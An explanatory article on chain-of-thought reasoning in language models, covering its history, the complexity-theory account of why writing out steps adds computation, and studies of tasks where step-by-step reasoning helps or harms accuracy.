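# Step-by-step reasoning in language models: its limits, and how fast and slow answering can be combined

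## What is step-by-step reasoning in language models, and how might it limit them?

A language model is a neural network that continues a piece of text; ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on one. In step-by-step reasoning, the model writes out intermediate steps, called a *chain of thought*, before giving a final answer. This helps models solve more hard mathematical and programming problems, often many more, and most leading developers now train their models to do it. Some researchers hold that it also limits the models, though they mean several different things by that.

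### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. To produce one, the network runs all the text so far through a stack of layers and computes a probability for every token that might come next. Software then picks either the most likely token or a random one weighted by those probabilities, and adds it to the text. The process then repeats with the longer text. Each run from input to output is called a *forward pass*, so a reply of 200 tokens takes 200 of them. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (Hagendorff, Fabi and Kosinski, 2022) describes this process as automatic and unidirectional, meaning that within a pass, the network has no built-in way to go back and check an assumption or try another route.

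The model also uses the same number of layers for every question. Nye, Andreassen and colleagues (2021) point out in *Show Your Work* that a model that has to answer immediately therefore cannot use more computation on a hard question than on an easy one. Writing steps first allows it to do so, because each token in the steps adds another forward pass. The model can also use the earlier tokens in later passes, so the text serves as a memory too. Hagendorff and colleagues compare this text to the notepad on which a person works out a sum.

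Suppose a model has to add 29 and 57, writing one digit per token. If it answers directly, it has to write the 8 before the 6, although the 8 depends on a carry from the units column that it hasn't written anywhere. Nye and colleagues trained models to write out the schoolbook method first, in what they called a scratchpad: 9 + 7 gives 6, carry 1; then 2 + 5 + 1 gives 8, carry 0; so 86. They trained the models on numbers of up to eight digits and tested them on numbers of nine and ten digits. Models without the scratchpad failed completely on the longer numbers, while larger models did better than smaller ones when they used it.

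Answering directly, with few or no written steps, is a model's *fast mode*. Answering after a chain of thought is its *slow mode*.

### From scratchpads to reasoning models

Nye and colleagues mostly had to train their models to use the scratchpad. About two months later, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, found that a large enough model needs only a few worked examples in its prompt. In one of their problems, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. The model answered 27 when the example in its prompt gave only an answer. When the example also showed the working, the model wrote 23 - 20 = 3, then 3 + 6 = 9, which is correct. With eight worked examples, PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, achieved the best score then known on GSM8K, a set of mathematical word problems. In September 2024 OpenAI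 released an early version of o1, a model that had learned to write a long chain of thought through reinforcement learning, which is training by trial and reward. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that o1 scored 74% on AIME, a competition for the strongest American high-school mathematicians, against 12% for the company's earlier GPT-4o. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek published its own method in *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025). It rewarded a model for correct final answers and for putting its reasoning between two markers, but not for the content of that reasoning. The model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, and its replies grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens, though the reward did not depend on length. A model trained in this way is called a *reasoning model*. In 2026 leading models are normally of this kind, and OpenAI lists o1 as deprecated.

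### The bat and the ball

Much of the argument about fast and slow answering borrows its terms from psychology. Stanovich and West named two kinds of mental process System 1 and System 2 in 2000, and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman later made the names famous. *Cognitive Reflection and Decision Making* (Frederick, 2005) explains them with two examples. Recognising your mathematics teacher's face as they walk into the room is System 1, because it is immediate and effortless. Finding the square root of 19,163 without a calculator is System 2, because no number comes to mind and a person can get to 138.43 only by carrying out a method they have learned.

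Frederick was more interested in questions where a wrong number springs to mind. In the best-known one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1 more than the ball, and the task is to find the price of the ball.

The ball costs 5 cents and the bat $1.05, but most people think of 10 cents. If the ball cost 10 cents and the bat $1.00, the difference would be only 90 cents. *Conflict Detection and Logical Complexity* mentions one explanation for the mistake, that $1.10 splits so naturally into a dollar and ten cents. Frederick found signs that even people who got it right had often thought of 10 cents first. On the answer sheets, 10 cents was sometimes crossed out next to 5 cents, but never the reverse.

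In fast mode, a language model answers the bat-and-ball question with only a price, and a weak model wrongly answers 10 cents. In slow mode, it would reason roughly like this: if the ball costs x dollars, the bat costs x + 1.00, and together they cost 2x + 1.00 = 1.10, so x = 0.05 and the ball costs 5 cents. The difficulty is in setting up this easy equation at all when a plausible answer is already available.

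Since the original problem appears widely online, a model could have memorised the answer. Hagendorff and colleagues therefore wrote 150 new questions of the same sort as Frederick's three. In one, a colony of bats doubles daily and fills a cave in 60 days, and the model must say when the cave was half full. GPT-3 (davinci-003) replied "30 days". ChatGPT-3.5 wrote an equation for the size of the colony, took logarithms and reached the correct answer, 59. The researchers also prompted the models to depart from their usual approach, telling GPT-3 to use algebra and ChatGPT to give the shortest possible answer without explanation.

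| Who answered, and how | Correct | Intuitive but wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People | 38% | 55% |
| GPT-3, directly | 5% | 80% |
| GPT-3, told to use algebra | 28% | 29% |
| ChatGPT-4, free to write steps | 96% | 0% |
| ChatGPT-4, told to answer only | 88% | 10% |

Writing out steps mostly stopped GPT-3 from giving the intuitive answer, but it helped much less with getting the right one, because 43% of the replies were now wrong in some other way. ChatGPT-4 is the more informative case, because without steps it lost only a little accuracy and still beat people by 50 points. A fast answer therefore need not be the one that first occurs to a person.

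Results from newer models support this, but unevenly. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (Wen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested OLMo3, an open model with published versions from every stage of training, on 200 variants of each problem. It compared the probabilities the model gave to the right answer and the intuitive one, with no written steps. The 7-billion-parameter model mostly favored the intuitive answer to the bat-and-ball question throughout training. The 32-billion-parameter model switched back and forth between the two answers, even while its scores on ordinary benchmarks held steady, so a single test of its fast mode could give either result depending on the stage of training.

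Jev, by contrast, is a commercial model that takes a list of options and returns a probability for each, with no reasoning text. Its makers describe it as a general "System One". In *Code Owns the Simulation, Jev Owns the Evaluation*, Yang, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave it the 150 questions from Hagendorff and colleagues as multiple choice, and it got 99% right. The multiple-choice format made the test easier than the one people took, because checking whether 5 cents fits is less work than finding it. Still, the options included the intuitive wrong answer, and Jev almost always avoided it.

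Jev did badly when it had to work something out and then use the result. Yang and colleagues had it play simple games in which each player picks a move and a table gives the payoffs. In one game, Jev's third move had the best average payoff, about 78 points. But the opponent had one move that was best for them whatever Jev did, and against that move Jev's second move earned 83 points and its third only 62. Jev put 79% of its probability on the third. Across all the games where the move with the best average payoff was the wrong choice for this reason, Jev chose correctly 33% of the time, which is chance. When the researchers asked separately what the opponent would do, Jev was usually right, and when they included its prediction in the next question, its accuracy rose to 94%. A single written intermediate result, which is about the shortest useful chain of thought possible, was enough to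 correct most of these errors.

Many researchers apply the psychologists' terms System 1 and System 2 to language models. The survey *From System 1 to System 2* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) likens ordinary language models to System 1 and reasoning models such as o1 and DeepSeek-R1 to System 2. The comparison is useful but loose. Even in people the division is less clear than it sounds, because *Single-Heuristic Reasoning* reports that people in a hurry still give most of the answers once credited to slow thought.

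### Four claims about a limit

In *Reasoning on a Spectrum*, Ziabari, Ghazizadeh and colleagues (2025) make the general claim that reliance on step-by-step processing "reveals a critical limitation", because people shift between quick and careful thinking as a task requires and language models do not. They also trained models toward each style of answer. Their argument contains at least four claims, and a person could accept any one of them and reject the rest.

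The most serious limit is that writing steps can turn a right answer into a wrong one. This can be tested by giving the same model the same questions with and without steps and comparing the results. The founding papers already contain some cases of harm. Wei and colleagues found that on problems needing only one step, a chain of thought brought a very small gain or a loss. Their smaller models wrote fluent but illogical chains and did worse than when they answered directly. Nye and colleagues trained one model to trace real Python programs line by line and another to state the output at once. With only 374 programming tasks to learn from, the tracing model got 5% right and the direct one 10%. In *A Survey of Test-Time Compute*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2025) attribute the harm to accumulating errors, since a mistake in one step becomes a premise of the next. But the Wei and Nye results come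 from models of 2021 and 2022, many of them small or short of training data. They show that the harm is possible but are weak evidence of how common it is in a model trained to reason.

A second complaint is that step-by-step reasoning can waste computation even when every answer is right. A thousand-token chain requires about a thousand forward passes, where a direct answer may need three or four. Ziabari and colleagues object that models answer simple factual questions with long explanations. This waste can be measured by comparing the number of tokens used at equal accuracy. In the bat-and-ball experiments by Hagendorff and colleagues, ChatGPT-3.5 wrote out steps in 97% of its replies by default. Forbidding the steps did not significantly change its share of correct answers, so on those questions they used extra tokens with no detectable benefit. The same ban lowered ChatGPT-4's share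 of correct answers by seven points, so steps that are wasteful in one model may be useful in another.

Reasoning in text may also limit a model because text carries less information than the network's internal results. During a forward pass, these results are long lists of numbers, which can hold far more than a word. At the end of the pass, software picks one token, and the last layer's results reach the first layer only as that token. Ji and colleagues add that a plain chain of thought is linear, without the brainstorming and backtracking that people do. That criticism is weaker now, because DeepSeek's model learned to stop, write "wait" and go back over its work in text. The survey *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that written workspaces grow with the computation and can become hard to use reliably over long stretches. Nye and colleagues, however, argued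 that forcing each intermediate state into a definite token should help by stopping small errors from building up. Comparing a text-writing model with itself cannot settle whether text is too restrictive. Settling that requires a comparison with a network that does its extra computation without writing.

The last claim is that both modes may be useful, but models cannot tell which one a question needs. Ziabari and colleagues write that models prompted for a chain of thought reason in steps whether or not the task calls for it. There was reason to want a choice from the start, because when OpenAI had people compare replies, they preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin on data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some language tasks. Jev has the opposite problem because it has no slow mode. In the trap games, it stayed at chance when told to first rule out moves the opponent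 would never make, and it improved only when a program outside the model split the question in two. To test a model's own judgment, researchers have to give it a mixture of questions, some better answered fast and some slowly, let it choose a mode for each, and compare its choices with what each mode would have scored. High accuracy alone does not show good judgment, because a model that thinks at length about everything may get every question right without choosing between modes.

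## Why does writing out steps help?

Writing out steps helps partly because it adds computation. It also helps because the training data often contains every link in a chain of facts but rarely mentions the first and last facts together, so a model may do better by working through the facts in between than by jumping straight to the last one.

### A fixed number of layers

Almost all large language models are transformers, networks in which each layer processes all the tokens of a text at the same time. A longer text gives each layer more to compute in parallel, but the fixed number of layers limits how many operations can run in sequence in a single pass.

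Written tokens raise that limit because each one feeds into another pass. If a network has 80 layers and writes 100 tokens, the last token can depend on about 8,000 layers run in sequence. A network can also add sequential computation by running the same layers repeatedly without writing anything. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) compares this approach with written steps.

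Theorists use complexity classes to describe what the extra operations make possible. These classes group problems by how the resources needed to solve them grow with the length of the input. The smallest class that matters here is TC0, which contains the problems that circuits of a fixed depth can solve. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes such a circuit as a network of gates, each of which computes NOT, AND, OR or a majority vote. A gate can take any number of inputs, and the number of gates can grow as, say, the square or cube of the input's length, but the depth, which is the longest path from input to output, stays the same. Adding up a long list of numbers is one problem in TC0.

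NC1 allows somewhat more depth than TC0. Its gates take at most two inputs each, and the depth can grow with the logarithm of the input's length, so every doubling of the input allows a few more layers of gates. P, which is believed to be much larger, contains every yes-or-no problem that an ordinary program can solve in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. NC1 contains every problem in TC0, and P contains every problem in NC1.

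A transformer that answers in one pass can solve only problems in TC0. Kolaitis and Sengupta outline the proof, which replaces each part of each layer with a small circuit and joins the circuits together. Attention, the operation that combines information from different tokens, takes a weighted average, which requires majority gates to compute. The number of layers doesn't change with the input, so neither does the depth of the combined circuit. The proof allows for numbers inside the network whose digits increase slowly in number as the text gets longer. With a fixed number of digits, the network can solve even fewer problems.

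Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* that the effect of letting a model write tokens before it answers depends on how the number of those tokens grows with the length of the input, n.

| Written tokens | What a transformer can solve | In plain words |
|---|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC0 | Problems that a fixed number of parallel stages can settle |
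| About log n | At most problems in the class L | At most what a program can do with a very small working memory |
| About n | All regular languages, and nothing beyond context-sensitive languages | At least every task that requires reading the input once while remembering one of a fixed set of states |
| Any fixed power of n | Exactly the problems in P | Everything a program can solve in polynomial time |

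Writing out only about log n steps, where n is the length of the input in tokens, adds little. For an input of 1,000 tokens, that is about 10 steps, and Merrill and Sabharwal could not name a concrete problem that so few would help solve. For the usual kind of attention, Kolaitis and Sengupta report a tighter result, that a model taking about log n steps can still solve only problems in the complexity class TC0.

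A model can clearly do more when it writes n steps for an input of n symbols, because it can then imitate any finite automaton. A finite automaton is a machine that reads its input one symbol at a time and remembers only which of a fixed set of states it is in, like a turnstile that is either locked or unlocked. The model imitates it by writing down the new state after each symbol.

For the last row of the table, Merrill and Sabharwal showed that a transformer can imitate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, at a rate of one machine step per written token. A Turing machine has a head that moves along a tape, reading and changing one symbol at a time. The transformer has no tape, so it reconstructs one from its own text, in which each token records what the head wrote and which way it moved. It adds up the past moves to find where the head is now, then finds the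 most recent time the head was there and copies the symbol it left. Conversely, a computer can run a polynomial number of forward passes in polynomial time, so a model limited to that many passes can't solve anything outside P.

These results concern what a network could do with some setting of its weights, which training may not find. The constructions also use an idealized form of attention and a slightly modified normalization step. They can require an impractical number of steps. For an input of length n, deciding whether a route exists between two points on a map of one-way streets takes about n² steps, or a million tokens when n is 1,000. Kolaitis and Sengupta call it a central challenge to relate such results to the behavior of trained models.

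### Five cups and a ball

Suppose there are five cups with a ball under cup 1, and someone swaps the contents of cups 1 and 3, then 2 and 5, 3 and 4, 1 and 4, 1 and 2, and finally 2 and 5. In slow mode, a model can write the ball's position after every swap: 3, 3, 4, 1, 2, 5. Each position depends only on the previous position and one swap, so each pass through the model is an easy computation, and it stays about as easy with six thousand swaps. The game is a finite automaton with five states, and n swaps take n written steps.

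In fast mode, the model has to get from the list of swaps to the answer, 5, in a single pass. If it followed the ball one swap per layer, a network with 80 layers would run out of layers at the 81st swap. A better method is to combine the swaps in pairs. The first stage works out the joint effect of swaps 1 and 2 on all five cups, and does the same for every other pair at the same time. The next stage combines those results in pairs. Three stages cover 8 swaps and ten stages cover 1,024. So a deep network could in principle follow quite a long game without writing anything, and a failure at 50 swaps would probably be due more to what the network had learned than to its depth. But the number of stages still grows with the length of the game, while the number of layers is fixed.

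Even a cleverer method probably couldn't solve the five-cup game in a fixed number of stages, because the game is as hard as any problem in NC1. A method that finds one ball could run five times in parallel, once for each starting cup, to give the whole final arrangement. Combining a long list of rearrangements of five objects is a standard "NC1-complete" problem, so a way to solve it in a fixed number of stages would provide one for every other problem in NC1.

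The argument fails for three cups because the game has a shortcut. If the cups are numbered 0, 1 and 2, swapping cups i and j moves the ball from cup x to cup i + j − x, keeping only the remainder after division by 3. When the ball is under the third cup, the formula gives x, so the ball stays where it is. If the ball starts under cup 0 and the swaps are 0 with 1, then 1 with 2, then 0 with 2, the sums i + j are 1, 3 and 2, and the final position is 2 − 3 + 1 − 0 = 0. Any number of swaps reduces to one long sum with alternating signs, and a TC0 circuit can add up a sum of any length. A more elaborate shortcut exists for four cups, but nobody has found one for five.

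*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) found in experiments that writing out steps improved the results of transformers with few layers on serial problems, including combining a series of rearrangements.

### An assumption that nobody has proved

The five-cup limit holds only if TC0 and NC1 are different classes. Most complexity theorists believe they are, but if they were equal, some fixed-depth circuit could track the ball through a game of any length. A single pass would still be limited to TC0, but that would no longer rule out solving the five-cup game.

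Whether TC0 equals NC1 was still an open question in August 2026. Kolaitis and Sengupta wrote that month that nobody knew even whether TC0 equals P. Since NC1 lies between the two, a proof that TC0 differs from NC1 would also have shown that TC0 differs from P. *TC0 wires*, an entry in an online list of open problems last checked on August 10, illustrates how weak the known lower bounds are. To decide whether a string of n bits contains an odd number of ones, a threshold circuit of depth d needs about n^(1 + c^(−d)) wires, where c is about 2.41. At depth 5 that is roughly n^1.012, barely more than one wire per bit. A bound of the same form for an NC1-complete problem, with c arbitrarily close to 1, would separate TC0 from NC1.

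AI systems have changed this field quickly. In November, Anthropic released a computer-checked proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic relative of the P versus NP question. The proof shows that circuits that add and multiply numbers need more than polynomial size to compute a polynomial called the permanent. But Lance Fortnow explains in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that the result gives no technique for separating traditional complexity classes, and TC0 and NC1 are both traditional classes. The limit on a single pass therefore still rests on a widely believed conjecture.

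### Facts that seldom appear together

Writing out steps can help even with a question that has only two parts, which depth can't explain. *Why think step by step?* (Prystawski, Li and Goodman, 2023) gives the example "What is the climate of France's capital?" Wikipedia's page on France names the capital, and its page on Paris describes the climate, but pages about countries don't usually describe the climate of their capitals. A model trained on those pages has often seen France linked to Paris and Paris linked to its climate, but has rarely seen France linked directly to the climate of its capital. If the model first writes that the capital is Paris, it can continue with the climate of Paris, which it has often read about.

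In terms of probability, the model knows A and wants to predict C, but it has seldom seen them together. If A affects C only through B, it can use the two links it has seen:

P(C | A) = Σ P(C | B) × P(B | A), summed over the possible values of B.

Prystawski and colleagues proved that reasoning through intermediate variables helps in a simple case, where the variables form a chain and the model is trained only on neighboring pairs. The training objective favors predictions that fit the data but also pulls them toward an even spread over all possible values. For neighbors, the best prediction under that objective is a blend of the true probability and the even spread. For variables that never appear together, there is no data to fit, so the direct prediction is the even spread alone. Going through the intermediate variables gives a blend that still partly reflects the true probability, so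 its bias is smaller.

Suppose the true probability of a yes is 0.9 and the direct prediction is 0.5. If the chain of links puts 80% of the weight on the true probability and 20% on the direct prediction, the stepwise prediction is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Each further link reduces the weight on the true probability, but the stepwise prediction remains closer to 0.9 than the direct prediction is.

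The researchers then trained transformers from scratch on artificial data, where they knew every true probability. They built networks of 100 yes-or-no variables with random connections and selected ten networks in which some distant variables were strongly related. For each network they generated a million training samples. In the main condition, each sample listed only variables from one neighborhood, in lines such as "X42=1". The researchers held 25 related but non-adjacent pairs out of the training data. At test time they asked the model for the probability of one variable in a pair given the other. The model either answered immediately, went through intermediate variables the researchers had chosen, or generated its own variables before reaching the target.

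Intermediate steps made the predictions more accurate, but only when the training data had this local structure. The models did about as well with steps they chose themselves as with the ideal ones. Models that used steps and local data also needed much less training than models whose data showed all the variables together. Since only the structure of the data changed, this is good evidence that local data can make steps helpful. We can't infer from it how much of the benefit of steps in a large commercial model comes from local structure in its training data.

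The two explanations also suggest different remedies. A model could answer the question about France directly if it were trained on more text that mentions the country's capital and its climate together. But if TC0 and NC1 differ, no amount of text would let a fixed network follow five cups through a game of unlimited length in one pass.

### Which tasks benefit

If steps help mainly by supplying sequential computation, they should help most on tasks that need it. The broadest test is *To CoT or Not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024), published before reasoning models were common. The researchers searched 4,642 papers from three conferences and found 110 that compared a chain of thought with direct answering, with 1,218 comparisons in total. On average, steps added 14.2 points on symbolic tasks such as sorting words or tracking objects, 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On all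 other tasks combined, average scores were 56.8 with steps and 56.1 without. The researchers didn't count this 0.7-point difference in favor of steps, because a chain of thought uses more computation and a fair comparison would give direct answering the same amount.

Published comparisons may favor tasks on which a method works, so Sprague and colleagues also ran their own, with 14 models on 20 datasets, and found the same pattern. Writing out steps improved scores by up to 66.9 points on GSM8K, the set of school word problems, and up to 41.6 on MATH, a harder set. It made little or no difference on common sense, language understanding and reading comprehension.

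Writing out steps raised scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam that covers subjects from law to physics. Sprague and colleagues found that up to 95% of the total gain came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or in the model's response. This is a crude way to sort questions, because an equals sign in the response partly reflects how the model approached the question. Still, the result would be hard to explain if steps helped with knowledge questions in general.

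Sprague and colleagues also examined whether writing out steps helps more with planning a calculation or with executing it. In one problem, Courtney counts 48 people, and Kelly says this overstates the number by 20%. Planning means turning the story into the formula 48 / 1.2, and execution means working out that this is 40. The researchers had models write the plan as a short Python program and then either state the answer immediately, work through the program in text, or pass it to a Python interpreter. For logic problems, they used a theorem prover instead of the interpreter. On many of the datasets, a plan followed by an immediate answer gave only part of the benefit of a full chain of thought. Working through the plan in text did better, and using the external solver did best in most settings. They conclude that a chain of thought is "a poor (but universal) approximation to such solvers".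 This fits the depth explanation well, because in execution each result depends on the one before.

The evidence for the statistical explanation is more mixed. StrategyQA and MuSiQue both have questions that require several facts. Writing out steps consistently improved performance on StrategyQA in 10 of the 14 models, but the researchers found no overall improvement on MuSiQue.

### Newer measurements

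Those models all date from 2024 or earlier and were prompted to write steps. Sprague and colleagues note that even then, ChatGPT and Llama 3.1 wrote out steps by default when given a reasoning problem. Adding "think step by step" to a prompt is therefore a poor way to measure the value of steps in a newer model, which may well write them anyway. A useful comparison has to suppress the steps or switch off the model's thinking.

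Writing out steps still helps small models. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) tested two open models from 2024 on 25 tasks. Steps raised average accuracy by 23 points for Llama 3.1 8B and by 25 for Qwen 2.5 7B, but used about 200 to 250 tokens per question instead of one. The largest gains were in arithmetic.

| Task | Llama 3.1 8B, direct | Llama 3.1 8B, with steps | Qwen 2.5 7B, direct | Qwen 2.5 7B, with steps |
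|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K word problems | 9% | 85% | 20% | 90% |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 0% | 66% | 2% | 89% |
| Counting objects | 41% | 80% | 49% | 79% |
| True-or-false expressions | 58% | 84% | 72% | 95% |

On recommending films and on spotting humorous changes to names, steps lowered the accuracy of both models.

A model also has to be good enough to use the steps. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) reports that writing out steps raised the score of Google's Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters from 65% to 90% on logic problems, while the version with 2 billion stayed at 62%. How much steps help the same model can depend on the kind of question. On spotting anachronisms, the larger version scored 87% without steps and 88% with them.

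Writing out steps still helps more recent models, even though their direct answers have improved. *WearableQA* (2026) asks questions about health data from wearable devices. Steps added up to 27 points for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 on questions about a single signal, and up to 14 on questions that combine several. For models with downloadable weights, the average gains were only 2.3 and 3.0 points. One model's largest gains aren't directly comparable with a group's average, but the paper also reports substantially larger improvements for proprietary models overall. Questions about this kind of data can require a lot of calculation, so the result doesn't contradict the finding of Sprague and colleagues.

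On other tasks, the extra steps often make little difference. Theory-of-mind tests ask what a character in a story knows or believes. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) varied the reasoning effort, a setting that tells a model roughly how much to think, and found no significant change on two such tests, ToMBench and ToMATO. *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on the individual characters of a text, compared models with their thinking mode on and off. Scores were essentially the same on four tasks that the models had nearly mastered, though one recent model, Qwen3.6-27B, scored higher overall with thinking off. *Look Light, Think Heavy* (2026) also reports worse performance with thinking on image questions that mainly require seeing what is in the picture, and suggests that the added steps may be a distraction.

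## On which tasks does writing out steps make answers worse?

Putting thoughts into words can make people worse at some tasks. In 1990 the psychologists Schooler and Engstler-Schooler showed volunteers a video of a bank robbery and then asked some of them to describe the robber's face in writing. These volunteers later picked the robber out of eight similar faces 38% of the time, compared with 64% for those who had spent the same few minutes on something else. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)*, Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024) used findings like this to predict where a chain of thought would harm language models. They tested models, with and without written steps, on versions of six tasks that people do worse on when they deliberate. Writing out steps made models worse at recognizing patterns in strings of letters, matching faces and learning labels with exceptions. Results on the other three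 tasks were mixed.

### Strings from a hidden grammar

Accuracy fell most on a task called artificial grammar learning. The grammar is a small map of points joined by one-way arrows, each labeled with a letter. Following the arrows from start to finish and writing down their letters produces a valid string. The model sees 15 valid strings and has to decide whether a new string follows the same rules. People can often do this without being able to explain how. In some studies, though not all, they did worse when researchers told them to look for the rules.

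Liu and colleagues generated 100 grammars with six points each. For each grammar, they drew 22 valid test strings of up to eight letters and made 22 invalid ones by changing a single letter, which gave 4,400 problems. Guessing would score 50%. One prompt asked the model for only "Yes" or "No", and the other asked it to reason before answering.

| Model | Direct | With steps |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
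| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

Three other Llama models lost about two points each, but their scores had little room to fall, because they were only between 54% and 61% without steps. Claude 3.5 Sonnet showed no loss, but it scored lower with steps than Claude 3 Opus did without them.

In one reply, GPT-4o reasoned its way to the wrong answer about DGBDQC, a valid new string. It wrote that all the example strings had seven letters, found nothing wrong with the new string's letters, and then rejected the string for having only six. The first five examples do have seven letters, but nine of the 15 have five or six. Checking pairs of neighboring letters would have been simpler and worked better. Every pair in DGBDQC (DG, GB, BD, DQ and QC) appears somewhere in the examples, whereas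 changing one letter of a valid string often creates a pair that doesn't.

The loss appeared in several settings. When the researchers made GPT-4o's choice of tokens more random, the gap stayed at 24 or 25 percentage points. Writing out steps still lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points on grammars with five points and by 17 on grammars with four. The loss disappeared only on grammars with three points, where accuracy was perfect with or without steps.

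### The 36-point drop

The paper's abstract gives a larger loss of 36.3 points, but this figure comes from comparing two different models. OpenAI's o1-preview always reasons before it answers, so Liu and colleagues couldn't test it in fast mode. Instead they compared its score of 57.7% with the 94.0% that GPT-4o scored when it answered directly. To save money, they used a sample of only 440 problems. The 36.3 points therefore include the effects of any other differences between the two models, as well as the effect of reasoning.

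An appendix contains a fairer comparison, within a single model. On apparently the same sample of 440 problems, GPT-4o scored 94.0% directly and 62.5% with steps, a loss of 31.5 points, so most of the headline drop remains. A more elaborate method, in which GPT-4o wrote five different thoughts and then voted on the best, scored 64.5%. But the sample covers only ten grammars, and GPT-4o's direct answers were better on it than on the full set. The loss of 23.1 points on all 4,400 problems is therefore the better estimate for GPT-4o. The loss for o1-preview can't be estimated this way without a direct score.

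All these models date from 2024, and there seems to be no published rerun of the grammar task on models from 2026. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) extends the idea to implicit bias tests, arguing that they also measure associations learned from statistical patterns, so reasoning might change their results too. It doesn't show whether a current model would still fail at the grammar task. Newer models may be better at checking a rule against all 15 examples, although o1-preview, already a reasoning model, did no better than GPT-4o writing out steps.

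### Faces and exceptions

In the face task, Liu and colleagues showed models a picture of a person and asked which of five other pictures showed the same person. In each of the 500 problems, all the faces matched the same description of race, gender, age, eye color and hair. Writing out steps lowered accuracy in all six models, though the drop in one was not statistically significant. GPT-4o fell from 64.0% to 51.2%, Claude 3 Opus from 44.0% to 29.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 97.8% to 94.8%. Two open models did worse than guessing even without steps, often because they answered that every picture showed the same person, so their drops are weak evidence that steps hurt. In one wrong reply, GPT-4o based its choice on ear shape and hairstyle, although the hair had the same length, color and type in every picture.

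The task with exceptions used lists of ten vehicles, each belonging to class A or class B. A description such as "drives on glaciers" or "drives in jungles" indicated the right class for about eight of the ten, and the rest were exceptions. Each vehicle also had a unique license plate. The model went through the list repeatedly and was told after each answer whether it was right. It stopped when it labeled all ten correctly in one pass or had made 15 passes. Its earlier answers and the feedback stayed in the prompt.

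GPT-4o needed 2.9 passes on average when it answered directly and 12.5 with steps, an increase of 331%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet went from 2.3 to 6.4 passes and Claude 3 Opus from 2.4 to 5.5. With steps, GPT-4o often hadn't learned the list by the end of the 15 passes, so its average understates the difference. Its accuracy with steps leveled off at about eight vehicles out of ten, which is what the climate pattern alone would give. Steps helped on the first pass, because a general rule is the best available guide to a vehicle the model hasn't seen. From the second pass on, the correct class of every vehicle was already in the prompt beside its license plate, and the model only had to look it up.

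### Tasks that trouble people but not models

The other three tasks involved contradictions, tilted glasses and a choice of apartment. People who first explain how two contradictory statements could both be true become worse at noticing the contradiction. Models had to judge pairs such as "If A, then it is always the case that B" and "A, but it is not the case that B". On one large set, GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 53.2%, close to chance, to 93.9% when it wrote out steps. Liu and colleagues point out that the people in the original study had no training in logic, whereas models have read a great deal of it. Even so, writing out steps lowered the scores of Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro by four to eight points on the two larger sets.

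In the glass task, one glass contains water and the other is empty. The problem is to work out how much water to add to the empty glass so that, when both are tilted, the water reaches their rims at the same angle. People do better by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words. For the five models tested, writing out steps changed accuracy by between −8 and +2 percentage points, and none of the changes was statistically significant. The researchers suggest this is because models have no experience of movement that words could interfere with. But with only 100 problems and scores not far above the 25% expected from guessing, the test could easily have missed a moderate drop in accuracy.

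The apartment task overloads human memory. In the original study, people saw 48 statements about four apartments, each statement for four seconds, and they chose better after a distraction than after deliberating. The models had 320 statements but could refer back to all of them while writing. When one apartment was clearly the best, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose it 81% of the time when answering directly and 95% of the time when writing out steps. Llama 3.1 70B did worse with steps, mainly because it often failed to give an answer.

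These explanations are reasonable, but nobody tested them separately. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that adapting the tasks for models may have removed the effect, and that an agent with limited memory might struggle with the apartments as people do.

They tested whether human failures are a better guide than chance to where writing out steps will make answers worse. They drew 100,000 random samples of 50 comparisons each from those that Sprague and colleagues had collected. None had as large an average loss as their own 50 results. This supports the method, though those 50 results aren't independent, because they come from six tasks and a handful of related models.

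### Instructions with conditions

Writing out steps can also make models worse at following instructions exactly. In *When Thinking Fails*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 541 requests with conditions that a program can check, such as writing at least 400 words or using no commas. When the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning, 13 of the 14 models met fewer of the conditions. Llama 3 8B fell from 75.2% to 59.0% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 86.5% to 79.5%. On a second benchmark, where some conditions depend on others, every model lost accuracy.

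The researchers also read more than 1,500 cases to see what had changed. Writing out steps helped with formats, such as wrapping a reply in quotation marks, and with unusual demands on wording, such as using the letter q six times. It hurt when a model planned its content at length and then ignored a simple limit on words or capital letters. Models also added things that seemed helpful but broke a rule, such as an English translation in a reply that had to be entirely in another language.

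The losses almost disappear in models with built-in thinking. Claude 3.7 Sonnet met 90.6% of the conditions with its thinking off and 90.2% with it on. DeepSeek-R1 scored 83.3% and DeepSeek-V3, an ordinary model from the same company, scored 85.2%, but the two also differ in their training. Much of the harm may therefore come from asking an ordinary model to reason, which gives it one more instruction to follow, rather than from reasoning itself. If so, the finding applies less to today's leading models.

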